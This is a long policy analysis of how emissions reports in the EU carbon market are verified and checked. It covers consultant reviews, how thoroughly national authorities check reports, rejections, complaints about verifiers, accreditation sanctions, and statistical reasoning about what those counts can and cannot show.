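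The review describes how authorities dealt with verified reports that contained mistakes, but does not give the number of such reports, which would have been the closest available measure of what verifiers had missed. Fifteen authorities asked the operator to correct the report, have it verified again and resubmit it. The consultants also asked how often authorities had to set the emissions figure themselves. In most countries this happened for fewer than 1% of installations, but the most common reason was that no verified report had arrived by the deadline, so the percentage mainly reflects late filing.

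Only two countries had raised serious concerns about a verifier's performance with an accreditation body. Eight others had identified problems but not yet passed them on, because they were still investigating, lacked staff or did not want to complain without solid documentation. Eighteen reported no problems. A country with one poor verification counts the same in these figures as a country with 100. Many authorities were still reading that year's reports when they were interviewed, and some would have found problems later.

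The review does not show whether the 18 countries that found no problems checked verifiers' work as thoroughly as the ten that found some. An authority that does not review this work will have no complaints about it. The authority that skipped consistency checks because it trusted its verifiers could truthfully report that it had found no inconsistencies. Its accreditation body, which relies partly on such complaints to decide which verifiers need attention, would then have taken the lack of complaints as a good sign. The consultants thought the system for reporting problems worked well overall, but acknowledged that this depended on authorities reviewing the reports effectively and on time.

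### Stricter accreditation at home, little contact abroad

The consultants saw a particularly marked improvement in accreditation. All 25 accreditation bodies that answered said they supervised their verifiers every year. At least 22 brought in technical experts. In one country these experts included other verifiers, and Larkin and colleagues pointed out the risk of a conflict of interest.

In at least three cases, a verifier with Phase II accreditation did not get accreditation for Phase III, or got it for fewer sectors, because it did not meet the new competence requirements. Two accreditation bodies also reduced the sectors that a verifier could cover, and a third suspended a verifier that repeatedly postponed a job that assessors were due to watch and never did it. Slovenian law allowed fines of €40,000 to €75,000 for a verifier that continued to work without accreditation.

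These refusals and sanctions are better evidence than the statements about procedures, because firms lose business as a result and an accreditation body would not take such decisions lightly. They show that the competence requirements were enforced in at least a few countries. The review doesn't give the number of applicants, so a refusal rate can't be calculated from it.

The rush to start Phase III on time weakened the first assessments. Accreditation bodies issued certificates by December 2013 and only afterwards watched the verifiers at work. The delay was hard to avoid, since verifiers do most of their work in the months before the March deadline. One accreditation body therefore made the certificate conditional on a successful observation later.

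Accreditation bodies also have to know where their verifiers will be working so that assessors can arrange to watch them. Verifiers must notify them of planned verifications by 15 November, and each accreditation body must send the competent authority a work programme by the end of the year. Twenty-two did so, but the programmes often lacked times and places because many operators hired their verifier after the deadline. Fifteen accreditation bodies received notice from all their verifiers, eight from more than half, one from less than half and three from none. The consultants noted that accreditation bodies had usually tolerated late notices in the first year and would have to become stricter.

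In most countries, the authority and the accreditation body were now in regular contact. In 24 countries they described the exchange as effective, and some held joint workshops or sat on each other's committees. This was a clear improvement on the lack of cooperation the Court had found in Germany, Poland and the UK.

Contact between countries was poor. None of the six countries that relied on verifiers accredited abroad had received a work programme from a foreign accreditation body, and only one had received the yearly management report, which describes the body's work. At least two did not know they should receive work programmes. Five accreditation bodies said they had sent their programmes abroad, but not all the countries concerned reported receiving them. One country that relied on foreign accreditation bodies thought the duty to report problems with verifiers did not apply to it.

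A verifier could therefore do poor work abroad without its accreditation body finding out. A small country with only foreign verifiers was most exposed to this risk, because it had no accreditation body of its own to ask. Larkin and colleagues recommended that accreditation bodies tell every country about any measure they took against a verifier, and also send their management reports abroad.

### How far to believe the answers

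Almost everyone the consultants interviewed had an interest in the result. The consultants worked for the Commission, which could use their review to follow up with countries that broke the rules, and they wrote a page of findings on each country. Officials therefore had a reason not to admit to skipping checks. Verifiers depended on the goodwill of clients and accreditation bodies, and those that agreed to a long interview may have been more conscientious than the rest.

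As precautions, the consultants did not show interviewees the list of expected answers, and they usually left countries unnamed in the main text of the review. If one consultancy had worked for an authority on related matters, the other interviewed that authority. They also worried about how to word the questions, because they wanted honest answers without suggesting that breaking the rules was acceptable.

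Even so, admissions of fault are more credible than claims of good practice. The ten authorities that said they lacked a review procedure had little to gain by saying so falsely, whereas an authority without one might well have described an informal habit as a procedure. Probably at least ten authorities had no procedure, and probably no more than 23 checked every report.

Commission guidance did not allow verifiers to skip visits to installations for the 2013 emissions reports. A small number of authorities said that verifiers had skipped some visits, or might have, for example at offshore platforms and simple plants with low emissions. None of the verifiers interviewed mentioned skipped visits in those countries. They may have worked for firms that had not skipped any, so this does not prove that anyone concealed a breach. But consultants who had spoken only to verifiers would not have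 learned of these possible breaches.

Interviewees could also be mistaken, because officials at a central authority might describe a procedure that some regional authorities did not follow. Sixteen countries had more than one competent authority, four had more than 50, and Germany had up to 250. The central authority often had no power to supervise the others and could not ensure that they reviewed reports in the same way.

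The questions favoured a positive result. The consultants concentrated on what was new in the regulations and on areas where compliance had been weak, and often asked whether a new rule had helped. Verifiers can judge well whether clearer definitions or better templates have helped, but they can't say how many errors they still miss.

### Later reviews and the 2026 evaluation

The Commission kept hiring consultants to look at verification. According to SQ Consult's *Supporting the Commission and Member States on EU ETS MRVA* (2015), the firm and its partners helped assess countries' compliance with the rules and followed up possible breaches with individual governments. SQ Consult's *EU ETS MRVA support in 2018-2019* (2019) mentions a fifth compliance review, which the firm carried out with Umweltbundesamt Austria and another partner, CCI. Both sources are short project descriptions and contain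 no findings.

Consultants also collected evidence for the AVR that the Commission adopted in 2018. In *Monitoring, reporting, verification, accreditation regulation for EU ETS*, SQ Consult and its partner used a survey, interviews and a literature review to list problems with the existing regulations and propose amendments. The Commission cited no figure for errors in verified reports when it explained why it was replacing the 2012 regulation.

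The same firm, SQ Consult, updated the guidance, ran the secretariat of the forum where national authorities exchange experience, helped amend the regulation and carried out the fifth review. Verifiers are banned from checking reports they helped to draft, and the concern behind that ban also applies to a consultancy that reviews how well its own guidance works. There is no sign that SQ Consult softened its findings, and few firms know the system well enough to do this work.

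SQ Consult also contributed to the latest evaluation of the EU ETS, which accompanies the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The proposal, published on 17 July 2026, would revise the system to fit the EU's climate target for 2040. The evaluation concluded that the system had achieved its objectives so far, and listed more efficient monitoring, reporting, verification and accreditation among several possible improvements.

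The Commission's contractors had sent out detailed questionnaires on how the rules worked for installations and shipping companies. On 29 January 2026, the Commission also held a workshop where more than 50 representatives of installations from across the EU discussed their practical experience and ways to simplify compliance. Operators can readily identify redundant forms and overly expensive checks, but they are poorly placed to judge whether verifiers are strict enough, and those that benefit from a lenient verifier have no reason to complain.

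The wider public consultation drew 540 responses and more than 400 position papers and other submissions. The European Commission's list of the main subjects raised includes free allowances, carbon removals, aviation, shipping, waste and the supply of allowances, but not the quality of verification. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, criticised the draft on five points, none of which concerned verification. The proposal describes the separate monitoring, reporting and verification system for shipping as a "robust framework" that absorbed recent changes without compromising overall data quality.

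Operators would save money and make fewer copying errors if they entered each figure once instead of three times. Fewer site visits or shorter verifications would also save money, but might let more errors through. Such cuts are worthwhile only if the savings exceed the value of the additional tonnes of emissions that go unreported. The Commission can estimate the savings from verifiers' fees, but it would need to have some installations verified twice to estimate the unreported tonnes.

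## What national authorities find when they check verified reports

The competent authority's own check of the reports it receives is the closest regular substitute for a second verification. The authority has six months, from the March reporting deadline to the September surrender deadline, to find errors while a correction can still change the number of allowances due. If it finds an error later, it has to reopen a settled year, as a German authority did in the dispute with a sugar producer that led to the Nordzucker judgment.

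Countries describe these checks in their Article 21 reports, the yearly returns on how they applied the ETS Directive. The European Commission published each country's answers for 2024. They cover at most 30 countries, because Liechtenstein had no active operators. Cyprus had not sent its return by late October 2025, so the Commission reused its answers for 2023. According to InfoEUROPA's *Mercado europeo del carbono en 2025* (2026), the Commission published a report covering 2025 on 9 November 2026, so the 2024 figures are one cycle behind the latest.

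The 2024 figures are fairly good evidence of how many reports authorities check, but not of how many errors verifiers miss, because countries reported very little about what their authorities found.

### Five checks on one report

Almost every authority checks whether emissions reports are complete and internally consistent. At the paper mill, an official would look for empty sections and check that the fuel figures multiplied by the stated factors give the stated total. Of the 27 countries that answered, 25 ran these checks for every installation, Ireland for 95% and Belgium for 37%. Basic checking has probably spread since 2014, when 23 of 31 authorities told the Commission's consultants they checked every report for consistency. But these checks mostly catch slips that the verifier should already have caught and that software can catch with little effort.

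Authorities also compare the report with the monitoring plan. This would reveal that a mill had used a more convenient emission factor than the approved one, but not that a boiler was missing from both documents. Twenty-one countries compared every report with the plan, while Sweden did so for only 5% of reports and Belgium for 7%.

Officials can also compare an operator's emissions report with the production figures it reports if it receives free allowances. If a paper mill's output rose by 10% while its reported gas use fell by 10%, the official should ask why. Of 23 countries that answered, 19 made this comparison for every report. The check is limited because both sets of figures come from the same operator, and the same verifier may have approved both.

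Comparing a report with "other data" could be the most valuable of the lighter checks, because a gas supplier's delivery figures, for example, could reveal the mill's unlisted second boiler. Only 18 countries gave a figure for this check, and 12 of them applied it to every report. But the European Commission doesn't list what counts as other data. It might include last year's emissions report, which wouldn't help if that report also left out the boiler.

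The last category, reports "analysed in detail", sounds the closest to a second verification. Countries differ most in this category.

### From 5% of reports to all of them

Fourteen of the 24 countries that answered said they analysed every installation's report in detail. Some of them, such as Malta and Luxembourg, have few installations, but the group also includes the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Finland. By contrast, Sweden analysed 5% of reports in detail, Belgium and Bulgaria 10%, Austria 20%, Germany 27% and France 30%.

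The table shows the European Commission's figures for the ten countries that analysed only some reports in detail, and for Lithuania and Poland, which analysed all of them.

| Country | Compared with monitoring plan | Compared with allocation data | Compared with other data | Analysed in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5% | no figure | 100% | 5% |
| Belgium | 7% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Bulgaria | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
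| Austria | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Germany | 100% | no figure | no figure | 27% |
| France | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Czechia | 45% | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Greece | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Denmark | 100% | 100% | 78% | 72% |
| Ireland | 95% | 100% | no figure | 95% |
| Lithuania | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Poland | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

The last column can't be used to rank countries, because the Commission does not define "in detail" and countries understood it differently. Bulgaria ran all the lighter checks on every report but counted only 10% as analysed in detail. Poland counted every report as analysed in detail, although it had compared only a fifth of them with other data. Lithuania did not compare a fifth of its reports with the monitoring plan, but counted those as analysed in detail too.

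Austria's row differs from the others in that every share is 20%, except the one for completeness checks. This would fit officials picking one report in five and running every check on it, which is close to what the Commission's consultants recommended in 2015 for authorities with few staff. If Austria picks different installations each year, it will cover all of them in five years, and checking 20% of reports this way may be more useful than another country's checks on all of its reports.

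Spain, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Romania and Slovenia gave no figure for detailed analysis. Spain, Italy and Romania gave none for any of the five checks on installations. A blank may mean that the authority did no such checks, that it kept no count, or that nobody filled in the box. The missing figures matter because Italy and Spain had the third and fourth largest revenues from auctioning allowances in 2024, after Germany and Poland.

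Both countries did answer for airlines and other aircraft operators, and said they had analysed every report in detail. Several countries that sampled installations lightly were also thorough with aviation. Germany and Bulgaria analysed every aircraft operator's report, and Sweden analysed 94%. Denmark and Ireland analysed only 30% of aviation reports, but 72% and 95% of installation reports respectively. So a low figure for installations does not mean that a country's authority is lax in general. Aviation reports are fewer (the system covered 393 aircraft operators) and more alike, since every operator calculates its emissions from the fuel it burns.

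Because installations differ so much in size, a small share of reports can cover a large share of emissions. Swedish officials checked 5% of reports, which may have covered much of the country's emissions if they chose the largest plants, but probably covered about 5% if they chose at random. The Commission published only the share of reports checked.

Fees explain little of the difference in how thoroughly countries check reports. Only Denmark and Northern Ireland charge installations a yearly fee, €6,874 in Denmark and €6,354 in Northern Ireland. Poland charges about €19 for a permit and approval of a monitoring plan, yet said it analysed every report in detail. It may fund many officials from general taxation, or its detailed analysis may be quick.

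### How coverage changes the number of faults found

Even if every country meant the same thing by detailed analysis, the differences in coverage would make their results hard to compare. The number of faults an authority can expect to find is

faults found = N × f × s × d

where N is the number of verified reports, f the share that are still faulty after verification, s the share that the authority analyses in detail, and d the chance that a detailed analysis exposes a fault. Nobody has measured f or d for the EU ETS, so the numbers in this example are assumptions.

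In a hypothetical country with 1,000 verified reports, 30 (3%) are faulty, and officials detect 80% of the faulty reports they analyse. If they analyse 50 reports (5%), chosen at random, they will find 1.2 faulty ones on average. If they analyse all 1,000, they will find 24. Comparing only these counts would make the verifiers look 20 times worse in the second case, although they are equally good in both.

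A clean result from a small sample is very weak evidence that a country's reports are free of faults. If the country had 30 faulty reports, the authority that checks 5% would find none of them in about 29% of years, and if it had 70, in about 6% of years. If the authority that checks everything found no faults in a year, it could be nearly certain that the country had no more than one or two faulty reports.

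The depth of the analysis matters as much as the coverage. If a country analyses every report, but so quickly that its officials find only 20% of the faults, they will find six. A country that analyses 30% of reports and finds 80% of the faults in them will find about seven. The assumed 80% is probably too high for any authority, because officials who only review documents can't find a source of emissions that the documents omit.

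Authorities can find more faults by choosing which reports to check. If officials can pick out 50 reports with a fault rate of 12%, four times the average, they will find almost five faults instead of one. That is a sensible use of their time, but the results can't be used to estimate the national fault rate, because officials will find faults in nearly 10% of the reports they check when the true rate is 3%. An authority that wants both to find more faults and to estimate the national rate could spend most of its time on suspicious reports and the rest on a random sample, and publish the two results separately.

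### Rejected reports

The European Commission's returns include one measure of what authorities found, the number of verified reports they rejected. For 2024, countries rejected 14 installation reports for non-compliance and 23 for other reasons.

| Country | Rejected for non-compliance | Rejected for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | 20 |
| Poland | 3 | 0 |
| Lithuania | 1 | 2 |
| Belgium | 0 | 1 |

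The 37 rejections amount to about 0.4% of the 8,704 installations in the system. The share of reports that verifiers wrongly approved could be higher, because an authority that finds an error may ask the operator to correct the report and have it verified again, without recording a rejection, or may put in its own figure. Most errors may therefore never be counted. The share could also be lower, since some rejections may not reflect a verifier's mistake. "Other reasons" could include a missing document, and the verifier might have pointed out the breach in a report rejected for non-compliance.

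The best reason to distrust the rejection count is how rejections are distributed across countries. France accounted for 30 of the 37 rejections, although it analysed only 30% of reports in detail. The 14 countries that said they analysed every report in detail rejected six in total, and 12 of them rejected none. If rejections mainly reflected errors found by careful reading, countries that analysed a larger share of reports in detail should tend to reject more.

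It is more likely that French authorities formally reject reports that officials elsewhere would send back for changes than that French verifiers are worse than others. Two-thirds of the French rejections were for reasons other than non-compliance, which suggests that many concerned the form of the report. The ten rejections for non-compliance are more interesting, and they would be much more informative if the French authorities published the tonnes involved and what the verifier had written in each case.

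No country rejected an aircraft operator's report, but this is weak evidence that aviation reports are better than installations' reports. At the installations' rejection rate, 393 aviation reports would produce fewer than two rejections a year on average, and none in about one year in five.

### When the authority sets the figure itself

Authorities in 12 countries made conservative estimates of emissions for 62 installations, about 0.7% of all installations. They made 87 estimates because some installations needed estimates for several years. Only 33 were for 2024.

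An authority may estimate emissions because a report was late, the verifier gave a negative opinion, or the operator breached the monitoring rules. A late report may never have reached a verifier, and a verifier that gave a negative opinion did its job by telling a paying client that its figures were not good enough. Only a breach that the authority finds in an approved report could count against the verifier, and countries did not report how many of the 87 estimates arose that way.

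The aviation figures suggest that late or missing reports explain much of this. Three countries made estimates for 17 aircraft operators, more than 4% of the total, in a cycle in which no country rejected a verified aviation report. Missed reporting deadlines were also among the main reasons for infringements by aircraft operators that year. For installations, the consultants found in 2014 that late reports were the most common cause.

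The 54 estimates for years before 2024 deserve more attention than they get. Some may stem from disputes that took years to settle, or from operators that had stopped answering letters. Others may stem from errors that an authority discovered long after a verifier had approved the report, which would be direct evidence that verifiers missed errors. Each authority could separate these cases from the rest in an afternoon.

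Penalties are even less useful for judging the quality of verification. Nine countries fined 31 installations in 2024 for surrendering too few allowances, but that count, like the 99% compliance rate, depends only on the emissions that operators reported.

### Errors in the data behind free allowances

The net effect of corrections is known for one kind of verified data, the past production and emissions that installations report when they apply for free allowances. An accredited verifier has to check these data under the same regulation. The Commission first calculated that installations would receive 2,791 million free allowances for 2021 to 2025. By mid-2025 it had adopted seven decisions to correct errors in the applicants' data. Together, these decisions added a net 2.3 million allowances, or about 0.08%.

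Verifiers had therefore approved some wrong figures, at least in this part of their work. The total effect was small, but it is a net figure, so large errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. On balance, the corrections gave operators more allowances, which means the original errors had mostly cost them money. Corrections that depend on operators coming forward will mainly show errors that hurt them, because an operator that discovers it has claimed too little will tell the authority at once, while one that discovers it has claimed too much or reported too few tonnes of emissions has a good reason to keep quiet.

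### Inspections

An inspector who visits a mill can find a second boiler that is missing from its emissions report. According to the European Commission, 18 countries carried out on-site inspections at installations in 2024, one fewer than the year before. They included France and Poland, where the European Court of Auditors had found no specific ETS inspections in Phase II. This looks like progress, although the countries did not report whether the recent visits were specifically about the ETS.

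The Commission also did not publish the number of inspections, so there is no rate to compare with the UK's 1% in 2012. Twelve countries, including Germany, Italy, Belgium and Bulgaria, did not report any inspections at installations. Germany, Belgium and Bulgaria also analysed only 10% to 27% of reports in detail, so most installations' figures in those countries depend on the verifier and the lighter desk checks. Sweden analysed the lowest share of reports in detail but did inspect installations.

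Authorities that can make only a few visits already know of some good candidates. In 2024, 97 of the largest installations had permission to use a less precise method than the rules normally require for at least one measurement, because the better one was technically impossible or too expensive. Thirty-one installations used a "fall-back" approach, which is exempt from the usual precision requirements, for about 2 million tonnes of emissions. About half of those emissions came from a single Dutch plant with a complicated set-up. Visiting both groups would mean inspecting at most 128 installations, or 1.5% of the total. Authorities also approved site visits by video link for 27 installations. Visiting these in person later would be an easy way to learn what a verifier misses on a screen.

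### Biomass in Wallonia

National authorities sometimes write to verifiers about the quality of their work, and these letters can be more revealing than the statistics. In July 2025, AWAC, the air and climate agency of Wallonia in southern Belgium, told verifiers that it had found gaps in how they had checked biomass in the reports on 2024 emissions (*Newsletter Vérificateurs ETS n°22*, 2025). It reminded them of the minimum checks required wherever an installation used biomass.

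A verifier's mistake about biomass can be expensive. CO2 from wood or other biomass counts as zero if the fuel meets the EU's sustainability criteria, and counts in full if it doesn't. A plant that emits 100,000 tonnes and attributes 40,000 of them to sustainable biomass would report 60,000. If the verifier accepted this without asking for proof, and half the biomass turned out not to qualify, the report would be 20,000 tonnes too low. Allowances for those tonnes would have cost about €1.3 million at the average auction price in 2024. The error is also more than six times the materiality threshold for a report of 60,000 tonnes.

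A meter can't show whether the wood qualifies, because the same gas leaves the chimney either way. The verifier has to examine certificates and delivery records. An authority can examine the same documents without visiting the site, which may be why AWAC noticed the gap in the verifier's checks. The reported total may still be correct, since the biomass may have qualified even though the verifier didn't confirm it.

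AWAC's finding shows how much the rejection statistics can leave out. Belgium as a whole reported one rejected installation report for 2024. If that figure and the newsletter refer to the same yearly cycle, at most one of the verifications that AWAC found inadequate can have ended in a rejection, and the agency must have handled any others differently. AWAC looked at how the verifier had worked as well as at the operator's total. The Court had found that none of seven authorities examined the verifier's work in this way in Phase II.

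The Walloon agency, AWAC, had validated almost all emissions for 2024 by July 2025, more than two months before operators had to surrender their allowances (AWAC, *Newsletter ETS n°66*, 2025). However, Belgium reported checking only 37% of installation reports for completeness. Either other Belgian authorities check far fewer reports than Wallonia does, or an authority can validate a report without doing what Belgium counts as a check.

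AWAC's *Newsletter ETS vérificateurs n°23* (May 2026) again drew verifiers' attention to biomass. The rules on biomass had changed since the earlier reminder, which would be enough to explain another one, though verifiers may have repeated their mistakes. The same newsletter covered new rules on soda ash, sodium bicarbonate and urea, which first applied to 2025 emissions.

### Which verifier?

The Commission publishes the results of these checks by country, not by verifier, so readers can only occasionally infer anything about individual firms. France, for example, had five accredited verifiers for installations in 2024, and one more from abroad was active there. With 30 rejected reports and at most six firms, at least one firm must have had five or more reports rejected. Whether that is a bad record depends on how many reports the firm verified and why the authorities rejected some of them.

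The authorities know which verifier approved each report, so they could calculate a fault rate for every firm, but most firms would have too few cases for the rate to be very informative. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, an authority that analyses 5% of reports would find a missed error about once every nine years for an average verifier, which has about 93 installations, and about once every four or five years for a verifier that misses twice as many. The staff and the rules would change before an accreditation body could tell the two verifiers apart. An authority that analysed every report would find about two missed errors a year for the first and four for the second, and could tell them apart fairly confidently after a few years.

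Countries could identify careless verifiers sooner by pooling their results, since many verifiers work in several countries. In 2024, 25 countries had at least one active installation verifier from abroad. If a firm made one error in each of five countries, each authority would put the error down to bad luck unless it saw the other four files.

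## Complaints about verifiers and the sanctions that followed

An authority that finds an error by a verifier should report it to the national accreditation body that accredited the firm, so reports from different countries about the same verifier go to the same body. That body can demand improvements, suspend the verifier, withdraw its accreditation or reduce the sectors it may cover. For 2024, countries reported 45 complaints about verifiers and 50 verifier non-conformities, which are faults in a verifier's own work. Accreditation bodies suspended one verifier, reduced the scope of two and withdrew no accreditations.

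The European Commission's *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025) reports that verifiers' compliance was "found to be high", lists these sanctions, and gives no other evidence. Rare sanctions suggest good verifiers if accreditation bodies find and punish most of the bad ones, but nobody has measured whether they do.

### From a suspected fault to a sanction

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) sets out the same three sanctions as the AVR, and the main steps towards them are also the same. It covers verifiers under the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), which puts a carbon price on imports such as steel and cement. The Commission wrote this newer regulation to be consistent with the AVR.

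A competent authority, an operator or any other interested party can complain about a verifier to the accreditation body. The body may also notice a fault during its yearly surveillance, and it can open an extraordinary assessment at any time. If an authority passes on evidence that a verifier broke the rules, the accreditation body must treat it as a complaint, even if the authority did not call it one.

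The accreditation body then has three months to decide whether the complaint is valid, hear from the verifier, take appropriate action and reply to the complainant. Suppose an inspector finds the paper mill's unlisted second boiler in June, and the authority complains about the verifier that missed it. By September, the accreditation body must decide whether the verifier skipped a step it should have taken or missed the boiler despite proper work. Only a skipped step would be a breach, because reasonable assurance allows for some undetected errors.

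The usual remedy is corrective action. Under the CBAM regulation, when a firm applies for accreditation, the accreditation body lists the non-conformities, the firm replies with what it has done or plans to do, and the body asks for more if the reply is inadequate. The body may, but does not have to, demand proof that the firm made the change or check for itself.

The rules allow the accreditation body to sanction any verifier that does not meet the requirements, and in some cases require it to. It must suspend a verifier's accreditation or reduce its scope after a serious breach, persistent and repeated failures, or a breach of specific conditions the body had set. It must withdraw the accreditation if the verifier has not fixed the problem that led to a suspension, if the verifier intentionally gave false information or concealed information, or if a manager or a member of its verification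 staff is guilty of fraud.

The CBAM regulation doesn't define "serious" or "persistently", so two accreditation bodies could treat the same conduct differently without either breaking the rules. We can also infer little from the absence of withdrawals. Except in cases of fraud and deception, withdrawal is compulsory only after a suspension has failed to work, and there was just one suspension in 2023 and 2024 combined.

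A verifier can also ask for a suspension, a withdrawal or a narrower scope, and the accreditation body must agree. A firm might do this after losing its only cement specialist, or because it no longer has clients in a sector. The two scope reductions in 2024 may have been punishments or business decisions, and the Commission's figures do not distinguish between these reasons.

A sanction takes effect on the day the accreditation body notifies the verifier. The verifier can appeal, and under the CBAM rules the appeal goes to the same body that imposed the sanction. The body lifts a suspension once it concludes that the verifier meets the requirements again. The article on sanctions does not cover reports the verifier approved earlier. If a verifier used a bad sampling method at 90 installations, suspending it would leave 90 doubtful emissions figures in place until the competent authorities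 checked them.

### When the verifier works abroad

Countries reported 58 active foreign verifiers for installations in 2024, counting a firm once for each country where it worked. Sweden had eight, compared with three verifiers accredited in Sweden. The European Commission cites the number of countries with foreign verifiers as a sign that mutual recognition of accreditation "continues to work successfully". That number shows that verifiers can find work abroad, but not that they are properly supervised there.

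If a verifier accredited in Germany does poor work at a Swedish mill, the Swedish authority must report it to the German accreditation body, because the Swedish accreditation body has no power over the verifier's certificate. Without that report, the German body sees only the verifier's work in Germany and whatever it samples during surveillance. If it suspends the verifier, the AVR requires it to inform the authorities and accreditation bodies of the other countries where the verifier is working.

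In 2014, the Commission's consultants found such contacts between countries to be poor. Ireland's return for 2024 is a small sign of improvement. All five of Ireland's installation verifiers were foreign, and it reported two verifier non-conformities, both resolved. Resolving them presumably meant dealing with a foreign accreditation body. No other country that relied entirely on foreign verifiers for installations reported a complaint or a non-conformity.

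### The 2024 record

The table combines several of the European Commission's counts for the ten countries that reported a complaint, a verifier non-conformity or a sanction. A dash means the country does not appear under that heading.

| Country | Installation verifiers: accredited at home / active from abroad | Complaints | Verifier non-conformities | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 6 / 3 | 21 | – | – |
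| Denmark | 3 / 2 | 14 | – | 1 scope reduction |
| Germany | 17 / – | 8 | – | – |
| Romania | 5 / 2 | 2 | – | 1 suspension |
| Croatia | 3 / 1 | – | 23 | – |
| Finland | 4 / 1 | – | 17 | – |
| Bulgaria | 3 / 3 | – | 6 | – |
| Ireland | – / 5 | – | 2 | – |
| Norway | 3 / 2 | – | 2 | – |
| France | 5 / 1 | – | – | 1 scope reduction |

Non-conformities and complaints were concentrated in a few countries. Croatia and Finland accredited seven of the 94 installation verifiers but reported 40 of the 50 non-conformities. Spain and Denmark accredited nine and received 35 of the 45 complaints. Croatia had at most five active verifiers, including one from abroad for aviation, so its 23 non-conformities average more than four per verifier.

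It is more likely that Croatian officials write down faults that officials elsewhere ignore or settle informally than that Croatian verifiers are unusually bad. Croatia, Finland and Norway all said they analysed every installation's emissions report in detail. So did 11 other countries, none of which reported any complaints or verifier non-conformities. If those 11 read their reports as carefully as Croatia did, it is hard to believe that they had nothing to report about any verifier.

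No country reported both complaints and non-conformities. This is odd, because an authority's evidence of a verifier's non-compliance is supposed to count as a complaint. Countries may be recording the same kind of event under different headings. The pattern could also be due to chance. If four of 30 countries reported complaints and five reported non-conformities, and the two were unrelated, the probability that no country reported both would be 46%.

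The four countries that rejected verified emissions reports for 2024 (France, Poland, Lithuania and Belgium) do not appear on either list. If the three lists were unrelated, the chance that no country would appear on more than one is about 10%. But some overlap should be expected, since a country with careless verifiers or attentive officials should appear on more than one list. France rejected 30 verified reports but reported no verifier non-conformities. Perhaps none of those rejections was the verifier's fault, but if any was, France did not report it.

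Timing may explain why Belgium left its entry blank. The Walloon agency AWAC wrote to verifiers about their inadequate biomass checks in July 2025, possibly after Belgium had completed its return for 2024.

All 45 complaints had been resolved by the time the countries reported, but "resolved" includes any that accreditation bodies dismissed, and the Commission does not publish how many led to any change. Denmark, which has five active installation verifiers, also closed 36 complaints from earlier years, bringing the total in its return to 50. One long dispute with one firm could account for many of these.

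Countries had resolved 37 of the 50 non-conformities. The other 13 were all in Finland, which had closed four of its 17, as well as 20 from earlier years. Finnish non-conformities evidently often stay open from one return to the next, perhaps because the accreditation body waits to see the verifier's work in the following season. That would take longer than accepting a written promise but would probably be better.

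### Why most countries report no complaints

Twenty-six of 30 countries reported no complaints about verifiers. Many countries have only two or three verifiers, so some would receive no complaints by chance. But if complaints had been spread across the 23 countries that accredit installation verifiers, in proportion to how many each accredits, only about five would have had none, whereas 19 did. Something besides the number of verifiers must explain the difference. One person may file many complaints at once, or countries may record complaints differently, and a missing entry may mean only that a country keeps no record of them.

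The people who know most about a verifier's mistakes often have little reason to complain, since an operator saves money when its verifier overlooks emissions. Operators do have a grievance against a strict, slow or expensive verifier, so some of their complaints may concern verifiers that did their job well. But they can also hire another firm the next year instead of complaining. Rival verifiers have more reason to report a competitor that wins contracts by skipping work, but they rarely see its files.

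Complaints about verifiers are left to the competent authorities, which have the verified reports and don't profit from errors in them. But they can complain only about problems they notice, and in 2014 some held back complaints because they lacked staff or documentation. Officials in a small country may also hesitate to complain about one of the few verifiers willing to work there.

A rise in complaints could therefore be a good sign, because the total would rise sharply if the other 26 countries began to record complaints as Denmark and Spain do, even if no verifier had become worse.

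### Sanctions a decade apart

The 2013/14 figures below come from the consultants' interviews with accreditation bodies and may be incomplete. The later figures come from the countries' reports to the European Commission.

| Cycle | Suspensions | Withdrawals | Scope reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 1 | no figure | 2 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The totals of three, two and three are too small to show a trend. If accreditation bodies had become twice as good at catching bad verifiers while the number of bad verifiers halved, the totals would look the same.

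The reason is public for only one of these eight sanctions. A verifier was suspended in 2013/14 because it kept postponing a job that assessors wanted to watch, a breach that an accreditation body can prove without any judgement about emissions. For the 2024 sanctions, the Commission identifies the countries but not the firms, and gives no reasons. France reported a scope reduction but no complaint or non-conformity, so the reduction probably began with the accreditation body's own surveillance or a request from the verifier. Romania's suspension may be connected to one of its two complaints.

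The Commission's November 2026 report on 2025 should add a year to the series. One more small number will add little to the evidence unless the Commission has started to publish reasons.

### Two explanations for rare sanctions

The expected number of sanctions in a year is

sanctions = V × q × r

where V is the number of verifiers, q the share that are seriously deficient, and r the chance that an accreditation body sanctions a deficient verifier that year. With 94 verifiers, a q of 2% and an r of 100%, accreditation bodies would impose about 1.9 sanctions a year. If 20% of verifiers were deficient and only one in ten of those received a sanction, the number would again be 1.9. The sanction count by itself can't distinguish between these cases.

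Assuming they had an average number of clients, deficient verifiers would check about 170 installations if they made up 2% of all verifiers, and about 1,740 if they made up 20%. A deficient verifier with a one-in-ten chance of being sanctioned each year would have a 59% chance of completing a five-year accreditation without a sanction.

The actual count is not much more precise, because five sanctions in two years are compatible with a long-run average of about one to six a year. Some of the five may have been scope reductions that the verifier requested rather than punishments.

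Accreditation bodies are unlikely to catch every seriously deficient verifier within a year, because they would need good information to do so, and 21 of 30 countries reported no complaints or non-conformities at all. They are also unlikely to miss nine out of ten, given their yearly surveillance, at least if the deficiencies show in the files. An intermediate case, such as 6% of verifiers being seriously deficient and each having a one-in-three chance of a sanction, fits the number of sanctions equally well. The Commission may be right that compliance is high, but the sanctions are weak evidence for it.

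### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to choose 20 of the 94 verifiers at random and have an outside team reassess them thoroughly, ideally by repeating some of their verifications. If two of the 94 were seriously deficient, the team would have only about a 4% chance of finding both. If 19 were, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least two. These figures assume the team recognises every deficient firm it examines. Even if it missed a few, 20 reassessments would be far more informative than another decade of sanction counts.

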